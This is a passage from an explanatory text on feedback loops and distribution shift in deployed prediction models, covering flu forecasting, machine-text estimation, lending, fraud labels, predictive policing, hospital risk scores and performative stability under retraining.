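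Critics mainly blamed changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could make people search for flu more often even if no more of them were ill. Suppose 5% of people have flu, and 10% of them search for a flu remedy, as do 1% of everyone else. If new suggestions raise both search rates by half, an estimate of flu prevalence based on the old rates will rise from 5% to 13%.

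Media attention to a single alarming flu season, the most common explanation at the time, can't explain two years of overestimates. The model had also not made errors of this kind during earlier flu scares. News coverage can cause overestimates, though. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found that searches for flu spiked as COVID-19 entered the news, with no matching spike in the CDC's reports of flu-like illness.

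Neither explanation involves feedback from the flu estimates. Google ran both the search engine and the flu model, but it changed the search engine to improve its service, not in response to a flu forecast. A published estimate could in principle have alarmed people into searching, raising the next estimate. Such feedback would be performative, but it isn't needed to explain the errors. In the terms used for Lee and Zrnic's mixture, most of the change seems to have been exogenous.

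Whatever the cause of the errors, adding recent labels to the search-based estimates roughly halved the average error. The labels came from the CDC, which publishes its figures a week or two late. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 without giving a reason. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* calls the project's reputation as a cautionary tale "probably misplaced", because the best-known critique followed an unusually bad season.

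### Telltale words in machine-written text

Estimates of how much text language models have written can fail in the same way. One method measures how often certain words appear in known human text and known machine-written text, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches a new collection. Word frequencies are the features here, as symptoms are in diagnosis, and the method assumes they are fixed within each class.

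Suppose a word such as "delve" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 21% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 5% of a journal's abstracts, the estimated machine-written share is (5 − 1)/(21 − 1), or 20%. Then the word becomes widely known as a sign of machine writing, and people who use language models start deleting it, so it remains in only 7% of machine-written abstracts. If the true share meanwhile doubles to 40%, the word will appear in 3.4% of the journal's abstracts and the estimate will fall to 12%.

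If writers deleted the word to avoid detection, this would be strategic classification, and the publicity for the method would have caused the error. But newer language models might also use the word less, which would have the same effect without any feedback. Human writers could also pick up the word from what they read, which would raise the estimate. If its frequency in human abstracts rose from 1% to 3%, the method would estimate 28% when the true share was 20%.

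Estimating the share from many words makes such changes easier to notice, because words that nobody has publicized will give a different estimate from the notorious ones. Fully correcting for the changes requires new reference texts for both classes. Researchers can easily generate text with current models, but it won't include the edits writers make before submitting. Human text is harder to replace. Abstracts from before chatbots existed have reliable labels, but they don't show how people write now.

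### When only approved loans have labels

Selective labels arise when a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan. Among the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, 20% of those with high debt and 5% of those with low debt would default at the standard interest rate. Suppose the bank approves everyone with low debt but only a third of those with high debt, chosen at random.

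| | All applicants | Approved loans |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 800 |
| Default rate | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Share with high debt among those who default | 63% | 36% |
| Share with high debt among those who repay | 27% | 11% |
| Default rate with high debt | 20% | 20% |
| Default rate with low debt | 5% | 5% |

P(x|y) in the bank's records differs from P(x|y) among applicants, even though no applicant has changed. If the bank took its confusion matrix from approved loans and applied BBSE to all applicants, 30% of whom have high debt, it would estimate a default rate of (0.30 − 0.107)/(0.364 − 0.107), or 75%. Covariate shift is the right assumption here, because approval depended only on x and so left P(y|x) unchanged. The bank can apply the default rates for high-debt and low-debt loans to the full pool of applicants, or count each approved high-debt loan three times. Either method gives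 an estimated default rate of 9.5%.

This repair requires the bank to have recorded everything that influenced its decisions. If loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, and those impressions helped predict default, approved high-debt borrowers would default less often than the rejected ones would have, and the estimate would be too low. The repair also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. A bank that rejects everyone with high debt has no data on their repayment and can get it only by making some of those loans and accepting the losses.

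### When a rejection counts as fraud

Some organizations fill in the missing labels with the model's own predictions, which Pombal and colleagues describe as common practice in fraud detection. If a bank blocks an application, it never finds out whether the applicant was a fraudster, but it still labels the case as fraud when it trains the next model.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a classifier flags half of those and 5% of the legitimate ones. The bank blocks 50 fraudsters and 495 honest people, records them all as fraud, and later discovers the 50 fraudsters it missed. Its records then show 595 cases of fraud instead of 100, and 83% of them are honest people whose applications resembled fraud.

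The bank's measured false positive rate will also be wrong, since the records no longer count those people as legitimate. If the next model flags similar applicants again, plus 5% of the applicants still recorded as legitimate, the bank will measure a false positive rate of 5%, but the true rate will be almost 10%.

Pombal and colleagues tested this on the real applications, in four rounds of training. In each round, they set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate based on the recorded labels. Among older applicants, the actual false positive rate rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. Setting a separate threshold for each age group did not solve the problem, because those thresholds also relied on wrong labels. Discarding earlier training data seemed to narrow the gap between the measured and actual rates, but it widened the gap between age groups.

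The bank could avoid the false labels by leaving blocked applications unlabelled. It would then be in the same position as the lender and would need to investigate a random sample of blocked applications or let a few through under supervision.

### The policing urn

Selective recording can also compound until the records bear little relation to the true rates. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show this with a model in which one police officer patrols two areas. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day:

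1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that color, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same color.

In the model, the officer discovers crime at the true rate for the area visited, which is a favorable assumption about the police. But nobody records crime in the other area.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black, the share will probably stay close to the initial 62%, and the police will never learn that the crime rates are equal.

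Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates differ, even if they are 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B tends to 100%. When half the patrols go to B, 52% of newly recorded crimes are in B. That raises B's share of patrols, which raises its share of new records again. If x is the area and y is crime, P(x = B | y) stays at 52% for actual crimes but approaches 100% for recorded crimes.

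The proof concerns the very long run. With rates this close, the number of records from A would have to grow about a thousandfold for the ratio of B's records to A's to double. The ratio grows faster when the rates are further apart or old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each record a 1% chance of removal per round. The busier area should have received 57% of patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

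Crimes reported by residents reduce the distortion because they enter the records regardless of where the officer is sent. If the records for the two Oakland areas gave equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, the paper's formula implies that the busier area would get about 60% of patrols. That is close to the correct 57%, but the calculation is valid only if residents report crime at the true rate in both areas.

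The police can correct for this by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the police should ignore 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B, which cancels the effect of the extra visits. They could instead keep every discovered crime and weight it by one over the probability of a visit, like the lender that counts some loans three times. Residents' reports need no correction, since they don't depend on where the officer went.

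Ensign and colleagues also applied the repair to PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering the data it received without altering the program. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the program's allocation varied widely from run to run without the repair, but fluctuated around the correct split with it.

The repair works only if the police know the probability of a visit to each area and that probability is never zero. Officers must also be equally good at discovering crime in both areas, and applying the repair doesn't test this. If two areas have the same amount of crime but officers notice twice as much of it in one, the repaired records will settle at a ratio of two to one.

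## Finding out whether the model caused the change

Suppose that in the year after the hospital introduces its deterioration score, the risk among flagged patients falls from 40% to 20%. The doctors may have treated these patients early because of the flag. Or a new drug may have arrived that year, and doctors gave it to everyone with alarming vital signs, whether or not they had looked at the score. The hospital's records of vital signs and outcomes would be the same in both cases.

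A drift detector, a program that monitors such records and raises an alarm when they change, can't distinguish the two explanations because both predict the same data. Data from more patients won't help, and neither will the earlier tests of P(x|y), which show whether it changed but not why. The hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients who get different predictions.

Some detectors also miss feedback altogether. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two common detectors on simulated self-fulfilling feedback. ADWIN, which monitors the features, reliably detected all but the weakest feedback from a deployed classifier, but it would also have flagged a change with an outside cause. DDM, which monitors for a rising error rate, never detected the feedback, because the feedback could make the classifier more accurate.

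### Hiding the prediction at random

The strongest design is an experiment in which the hospital calculates the score for everyone but hides the flag from doctors for a random selection of flagged patients. Apart from whether doctors see the flag, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. A new drug or a bad winter affects both. If their outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, showing the flag caused the difference.

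The experiment can also measure how much of a change came from each source. Suppose that a year after deployment, flagged patients have a 30% risk if the flag is hidden and a 15% risk if doctors see it. Outside causes then explain the fall from 40% to 30%, and showing the flag explains the further fall to 15%.

The number of patients needed comes from the same formula as the earlier comparison of sensitivities. To detect a fall from 40% to 20% with a test at the 5% level and 80% power, each group needs

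n = 7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.20² = 78.5

or 79 flagged patients. The score flags a fifth of patients, so the hospital would find enough of them among about 790 admissions. If it compared everyone instead of only the flagged patients, it would need about 1,760, because the outcomes of unflagged patients add noise but no information about the flag. Smaller effects take far more patients.

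| Risk with the flag shown (40% if hidden) | Flagged patients per group | Total admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79 | 790 |
| 30% | 353 | 3,500 |
| 35% | 1,470 | 14,700 |
| 38% | 9,330 | 93,300 |

The last row is the earlier case in which a quarter of flagged patients got a treatment that reduced their risk by 20%. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) uses the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

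They also give a formula for the minimum sample size. If a and b are the risks in the two groups, it is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

for a test at the 5% level. For risks of 40% and 20% this gives only 40 patients per group. The formula finds the sample size at which the expected difference would just reach significance, and the observed difference will be smaller than expected about half the time. A hospital that used 40 patients per group would therefore have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and could easily conclude that its score did nothing.

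Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a more drastic experiment than hiding the flag. Before anyone trains a model, their method assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, then compares the outcomes of the two groups. This can reveal feedback before deployment, but a doctor would sometimes see a reassuring prediction for a patient in danger.

The simple comparison of averages assumes that predictions affect everyone in much the same way. It would miss the effects in the earlier case, where doctors treated younger flagged patients and gave up on older ones, because the average risk was 40% with or without the flag. Comparing outcomes within each age group would reveal both effects but would require about twice as many patients.

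Hiding the flag may also fail to remove its influence. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that people who use a score may learn how it behaves and apply that knowledge to cases without a score. If doctors came to recognize the vital signs that trigger a flag, patients with hidden flags would benefit too, and the experiment would underestimate the score's effect. One remedy is to assign whole wards or teams at random instead of individual patients. This also helps if nurses take time from other patients to look after flagged ones, because comparing individuals on the same ward would make that shift look like a benefit of the flag. However, patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so the hospital would need more patients.

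### Is it ethical to withhold a warning?

If the score works as well as in the example, hiding 79 flags would lead to about 16 deteriorations that early treatment would have prevented. If the hospital hid one flag in ten instead of one in two, it would need to hide only about 51 flags, which would lead to about 10 extra deteriorations. The experiment would then take about 2,500 admissions instead of 790.

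Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a risk score from some patients can be the more ethical choice. They propose a holdout set, a random group of people who get no score, to keep the score accurate over time. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would get the best usual care but no score at their first scan, so some would miss out on aspirin that the score would have prompted. But the researchers argue that without a holdout set, the estimates would eventually become wrong for everyone, because the records would understate the risk of women whom aspirin had protected.

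This argument depends on how much harm a missing score does. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings it would be unacceptable to withhold the score from even one person. They consider withholding easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and which dentists can usually find without a score. It is also easier to justify before anyone knows whether the score helps. After a trial like the one of ECG warnings in Taiwan, a hospital with the same system would have a much weaker case for hiding the warnings. But if it had too few staff to respond to every warning, it could choose by lottery which ones to act on, and so learn the effect without withholding any care it could have provided.

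### What a log of predictions can show

A hospital that can't run an experiment can still record every prediction it shows, along with the patient's features and outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when such a log is enough to estimate

E[Y | x, do(ŷ)]

This is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" means the prediction is set rather than observed. Patients who get a high score are sicker than others, so their outcomes alone don't show the effect of a high score.

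The quantity is useful because it stays the same when the hospital replaces its model, provided that each person's outcome depends on the prediction they got and not on other details of the model. P(y|x) changes, because a new model gives different predictions to the same patients. The proposed method, "predicting from predictions", trains a second model with both x and ŷ as inputs. To forecast the effect of a new model, the hospital would feed x and the new model's predictions into this second model.

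This generally fails if the deployed score is a fixed function of the features. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with abnormal vital signs and nobody else, and its log shows that 20% of flagged patients deteriorate. The flag may have halved a 40% risk, or the risk may always have been 20% and the flag does nothing. Distinguishing these cases would require data on patients with abnormal vital signs and no flag, and the log contains none.

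A second model may then learn the wrong explanation. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed this by adding simulated feedback to US census data on income. The deployed model was a fixed linear function that predicted incomes well, and the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the deployed model's predictions. When the researchers switched to a deployed model with unrelated predictions, the second model made larger errors than a model that had ignored the predictions.

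Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which a log can be enough. The simplest is that the predictions are partly random. If patients with the same vital signs sometimes get a flag and sometimes don't, the hospital can compare them. The log then supports conclusions about any new model, provided the old model had some chance of making the same predictions for each kind of patient. The randomness can come from an experiment or from another source, such as the noise some organizations add to predictions to protect privacy. In the census simulation, a little noise was enough with 200,000 training examples. A bank would find this harder because random predictions could mean random interest rates, which the researchers say the rules for lenders currently prevent.

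Identification is also possible if the deployed model is overparameterized, which here means that it is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcome. Suppose the analyst knows that this relationship is a straight line, and that the prediction's effect is proportional to its size:

y = ax + bŷ

The deployed model, however, uses a curve, ŷ = x + 0.4x². Suppose the logged outcomes follow y = 3x + 0.2x². If the direct relationship between x and y is a straight line, all of the curvature must have come from the predictions, so b = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and a = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The analyst has to know that the direct relationship is straight. If it is curved, this calculation will attribute that curvature to feedback, and the analyst will not be able to detect the error from the log.

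In the last situation, the prediction takes only a few distinct values, such as "flag" and "no flag". If risk would otherwise rise smoothly with a patient's vital signs, a sudden drop at the threshold for a flag must come from the flag, as in the Stanford study of deterioration alerts. To extend the result to patients far from the threshold, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the prediction adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone. This assumption is often unrealistic. If early treatment halves every patient's risk, the risk might drop from 20% to 10% at the threshold, but from 60% to 30% for a much sicker patient.

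When they changed the census simulation to meet each condition in turn, the second model predicted about as well as a model trained on data from the new deployment. They still recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because conclusions about very different predictions depend more on the assumptions. In all three situations, the hospital must have kept the predictions, which few benchmark datasets include.

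### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

A threshold made it possible to study the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. Every year the system estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. School counselors used the labels to decide which students to look at first. If the system worked, a high-risk label would be self-defeating because it would raise the student's chance of graduating on time.

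*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses records of about 215,000 students. The system ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones.

To find out whether the labels had any effect, the researchers used the rule that assigned them. A student was labeled high-risk if the estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. As in the Stanford study, the researchers fitted a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap between the lines there, using only students within one point of the cutoff. They included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

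| Change of label | Students | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The study also doesn't show that the labels were useless. An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, but detecting it with 80% power would take about four times as many students near the cutoff. If the department had randomly assigned the two labels to the same 1,888 students, the standard error would have been about 1.7 points instead of 3.5, because the researchers would not have had to estimate the slope of each line as well as the gap.

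Schools may not have done much with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. So we can't tell whether few students got extra help or many got help that didn't work.

The feedback was probably too small to matter for estimating the statewide graduation rate. About 11% of students got the high-risk label. If the label raised graduation by 4.8 points across that whole group, the statewide rate would rise by about half a point. An effect at the top of the confidence interval would raise the statewide rate by 1.3 points.

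The study also shows why miscalibration alone is poor evidence of feedback. The system consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating, as it would if its warnings had prompted schools to help. But about 80% of White students with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated. That 45-point gap is much larger than any effect within either confidence interval, so most of it probably had another cause, although the intervals apply only near the cutoff.

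### Monitoring only untreated patients

A hospital could also look only at patients who did not get the early treatment. The treatment can't have changed their outcomes, so if those with a given score start to deteriorate more often, something other than the treatment must be responsible. This method detects outside change, but the hospital has to infer feedback from whatever change remains.

This is difficult because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose half of the flagged patients look very ill and have a 60% risk without treatment, while the other half look better and have a 20% risk. If doctors start treating those who look very ill, the average risk among untreated flagged patients falls from 40% to 20%, even though no patient's risk without treatment has changed.

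Feng and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes it valid to monitor untreated patients for a change in risk:

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If doctors also use other information, such as how ill a patient looks, the hospital can record it and compare patients who share that too.
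- Time-constant selection bias: doctors may use information that nobody records, so untreated patients can differ from the rest, but the difference in risk at each prediction must stay the same over time.

For example, suppose flagged patients would have an average risk of 40% without treatment, but those whom doctors leave untreated have a risk of 30%. If the risk without treatment rises to 50% across all flagged patients and the gap stays at 10 points, the untreated group's risk rises to 40%, and the hospital can see the change. But if doctors also get better at choosing whom to treat and the gap grows to 20 points, the untreated group's risk stays at 30%, and the hospital cannot see the change. The hospital cannot check either condition from the untreated patients' records alone.

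To detect a change quickly, Feng and colleagues use a CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum. In outline:

1. Use an initial group of untreated patients to estimate how often patients with each prediction have the outcome.
2. For each new untreated patient, calculate how far the outcome differs from what earlier patients would lead one to expect.
3. Add up these differences from every possible starting date to the present, and plot the largest total, ignoring its sign.
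4. Simulate many series of patients in which nothing changes, and use them to set a limit that the total would rarely cross by chance. Raise an alarm if the real total crosses it.

If the expected risk is 30%, a patient who deteriorates adds 0.7 to the sum and one who doesn't subtracts 0.3. If the true risk rises to 40%, the sum grows by 0.1 per patient on average. After 200 patients it would be around 20, while chance alone would typically move it by about 6.5.

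The chart works poorly if doctors trust the model too much. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the change in risk was largest among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than it did when doctors ignored the model, because hardly any of the affected patients remained untreated. Doctors in this hospital treat every flagged patient, so the chart would contain no information about those patients.

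Feng and colleagues tried the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

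The researchers offer several explanations for the change. The anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and infections may have affected patients' health. Feedback could not have caused the change, because the model was never in use and the researchers ran it on old records. The study therefore shows that the chart can detect an outside change, but not that it can do so while a model is influencing treatment. The evidence for the change is moderate, since the researchers set the chance of a false alarm at 20%. The department's new practice could also have changed which patients counted as untreated, which would violate the method's assumptions.

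Experiments don't always detect a change faster. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, which doctors could use to decide who should have a follow-up appointment. Assigning appointments partly at random gave faster alarms when the change affected patients with appointments, who would otherwise have been the smaller group, but slower alarms when it affected patients without them. A method that ignored the doctors' choices was the fastest in some simulations and among the slowest in others. The advantage of random assignment is that the hospital doesn't have to assume it has recorded everything that influenced the doctors.

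### Alternating the predictions

All these designs look for effects on the outcomes of the people who get the predictions. A model can also change which cases arrive later, as when a bank approves one kind of applicant and more people like them apply. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a method called CheckerBoard detection for this kind of feedback. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of one feature into regions, and give neighboring regions opposite predictions, whatever the true labels are. After a fixed number of cases, such as 1,000, swap the predictions, and keep swapping at the same interval.
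2. In each interval, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100. For each class, measure whether cases with correct predictions have become more or less common, and do the same for cases with wrong predictions.
3. After many intervals, test whether the changes differ between correct and wrong predictions.

If approval attracts similar applicants, a region should grow while the bank approves people in it and shrink after the swap. The effect of a recession is unlikely to reverse every 1,000 applications, so the method can separate feedback from most outside changes. But it would miss the effect of the hospital's early treatment, which starts as soon as a patient is flagged and so would be the same at the start and end of an interval.

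Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which a prediction made similar cases more common. It detected strong feedback reliably, and longer intervals helped it detect weaker feedback. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual changes also did little harm in the simulations, but the researchers note that a cluster of cases drifting from one region to another could look like feedback.

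When there was no feedback, the method wrongly detected it in 0–20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The paper describes this as low, but the significance level was 1%, so the false positive rate was sometimes far higher than intended. An organization could repeat the whole test before acting on a positive result.

No real datasets with known feedback existed, so the researchers added simulated feedback to three existing datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for loans and drinking water unless the feedback was very weak. It failed completely for credit card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, so only about one in six groups of 100 cases would contain any fraud.

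The method also needs to start early, because once a deployed model has attracted all the cases it will attract, the mix of cases stops changing and there is nothing left to detect. An organization can let its own model handle some of the cases during the test, but when that model also caused feedback, detection became noticeably worse once it handled a quarter of them.

The biggest obstacle is that the method requires deliberately wrong predictions. Each region receives each prediction half the time, so about half of the predictions are wrong, however easy the cases are. A film recommendation site could probably tolerate this for a small share of its visitors. A bank would have to approve some loans it expected to lose money on and reject some reliable borrowers. A hospital could not reasonably tell doctors that patients with signs of sepsis were safe.

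## Retraining a model that changes its own data

Many organizations never find out what caused a change and retrain their model on recent data. This works well after an outside label shift. If the flu clinic retrains in January on patients with confirmed diagnoses, the new model will estimate a 67% chance of flu for patients with fever and cough, as the reweighted summer model would. The main drawback is delay. If flu falls to 10% of patients in February, the January model will still estimate 67% for these patients when the right figure is 47%.

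When the model causes the change, each new version alters the data that developers will use to train the next one. Repeated retraining may then converge on a stable model, cycle through the same models or make people worse off.

### A forecast that lowers the flu rate

Suppose a health agency publishes a forecast, θ, of the share of people who will catch flu in the coming winter. A higher forecast persuades more people to get vaccinated, so the actual share is 0.3 − 0.5θ. Without a forecast, 30% of people catch flu. The agency publishes that figure as its first forecast, and each year after that it publishes the previous winter's rate.

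| Winter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 18.75% | 20.6% |
| Actual rate | 15% | 22.5% | 18.75% | 20.6% | 19.7% |

The forecasts overshoot by less each time and settle at 20%. This is the only forecast that comes true, because 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. At each step, the developer deploys a model θₜ, collects data from the resulting distribution D(θₜ), and picks the next model to fit those data as well as possible:

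θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Z is a case, with its features and label, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about that case. For the agency, the loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 if a person catches flu and 0 otherwise. The forecast θ that minimizes the average loss on last winter's data is last winter's flu rate.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. The forecast of 20% is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that stability is easy to check by collecting data under the current model, training a new model on those data, and seeing whether the new model fits them better.

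A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that confirming a model is optimal is much harder, because the developer has to know how every other model would have done after its own deployment.

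The two models can differ. The agency's optimal forecast is 27.5%, although only 16.25% of people would then catch flu. The forecast is about 11 percentage points too high, but it scares enough people into vaccination that flu becomes rarer, and rare outcomes are easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.149, compared with 0.160 for a forecast of 20%, which would come true.

### How strong can the feedback be?

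Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable model if

ε < μ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
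- μ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value. A large μ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, or how much its slope with respect to the parameters can change when a data point or the parameters change.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/μ. In the flu example, raising the forecast by one point changes the flu rate by half a point, so ε is 0.5. For squared error, μ and β are both 2, so the ratio is 0.5, which is why the error halves every winter in the table.

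Suppose people respond more strongly, so that the flu rate is 0.44 − 1.2θ, or zero if that is negative. A forecast of 20% would still come true, but ε is now 1.2 and the condition fails. The agency first forecasts 44%. So many people get vaccinated that nobody catches flu, and the agency forecasts 0% for the following winter. Nobody gets vaccinated that winter, 44% catch flu, and the agency forecasts 44% again.

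The agency could break this cycle by moving its forecast only halfway towards the latest rate. The forecasts would then be 44%, 22%, 19.8% and about 20%. Smaller steps help because the forecast is self-defeating. If it were self-fulfilling and equally strong, smaller steps would only slow its movement away from the stable value.

The condition also requires the loss to be strongly convex, not just convex. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining moves the model's parameter back and forth between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback is.

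### A treatment threshold that has no stable prediction

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would invalidate it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that some forecast must come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner simplify the argument. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so if the outcome responds continuously, it must equal the forecast at some value from 0% to 100%.

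When doctors treat patients above a fixed predicted risk, their response changes abruptly at that threshold rather than continuously with the prediction. In the hospital example, flagged patients have a 40% risk of deteriorating, and early treatment halves it. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%.

1. The first model predicts 40% for flagged patients, so doctors treat them and 20% deteriorate.
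2. The hospital retrains on these records. The new model predicts 20%, so doctors stop the treatment and 40% deteriorate.
3. The hospital retrains again, and the model goes back to predicting 40%.

No single prediction for this group can be right, because any prediction above 30% leads to a risk of 20%, and any other prediction leads to a risk of 40%. Because of retraining, the score now leads to treatment in only half of the rounds. Per 1,000 patients, 80 deteriorate in the rounds with treatment and 120 in the rounds without it.

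Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever people act on thresholds. They cite Wisconsin's dropout warning system, though the Stanford deterioration alert gives clearer evidence of a jump.

Cycles can also occur without a sharp threshold. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study clinical scores where the intervention increases smoothly with the score, so a higher score lowers the risk. Each new score is then a decreasing function of the previous one. If the slope of that function is −1 or below at the point where the two scores are equal, successive scores end up alternating between two values. Otherwise they may converge to a score that accounts for the intervention it prompts. The researchers also prove that a better method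 of fitting the model can lead to worse predictions in use, so a hospital might reject an improved model for the wrong reason.

In one of their examples, a drug increases the risk of emergency admission. The first score reflects this, and doctors take high-risk patients off the drug. The retraining data still list these patients as taking it, because the hospital recorded their features before the doctors acted. The next score therefore underestimates how dangerous the drug is.

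### Randomizing between models

Farina and Perdomo show that stability is always possible if the developer can randomize among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on all the data the mixture produced. Their result requires no assumption about how people respond.

In the hospital, a mixture can be made as close to stable as desired if a coin toss decides whether a flagged patient's predicted risk is exactly 30% or very slightly higher. Half of the flagged patients then get the treatment, 30% of all flagged patients deteriorate, and no other model would fit the pooled records noticeably better. But 100 patients per 1,000 still deteriorate, the same as the average over the cycle. The mixture makes the predictions consistent with the data but does not improve the treatment decisions.

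Something similar happens if the hospital retrains on all its past records instead of only the latest round. If each round has the same number of patients, the predictions are 40%, 30%, 33%, 30%, 32%, 30% and so on, getting closer to 30%. Doctors still start or stop the treatment every round, but anyone watching the predictions would think the problem had gone away.

Finding a stable mixture used to take a great many deployments, but a company may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d log(1/δ) for convex losses, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerated departure from stability. They also prove that if εβ/μ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture their method finds gives a single stable model.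 Averaging doesn't work for the hospital, because its distribution map jumps at the threshold. The average prediction would be about 30%, which is wrong whether or not doctors treat.

### A stable model can be harmful

Suppose doctors withhold treatment from patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, and this raises these patients' true risk from 40% to 60%, as in the earlier self-fulfilling example. The hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 60% for these patients. Doctors continue to withhold treatment, so 60% continue to deteriorate. The model is now stable and perfectly calibrated, but 40 more patients per 1,000 deteriorate than before anyone used it.

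Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because a developer never finds a reason to doubt a stable model in the data it produces.

Choosing the performatively optimal model would not help these patients either. A model that predicted 60% would have an average squared error of 0.24 for them. A model that got them treated would have to predict 30% or less when their true risk was 40%, which would give an error of at least 0.25, so the harmful model is the optimal one. Both concepts concern the accuracy of predictions and do not treat a deterioration as worse than a recovery.

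A developer can lower the loss after deployment by fitting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering. Steering leads the agency to exaggerate its flu forecast.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study a forecaster who repeatedly estimates the rate of a yes-or-no outcome. They assume the rate responds linearly to the latest estimate and may take time to adjust. A forecaster who always publishes the last observed rate ends up with no bias. One who minimizes the long-run squared error generally stays biased forever, because the bias lowers that error by pushing the true rate closer to 0% or 100% than an unbiased estimate would.

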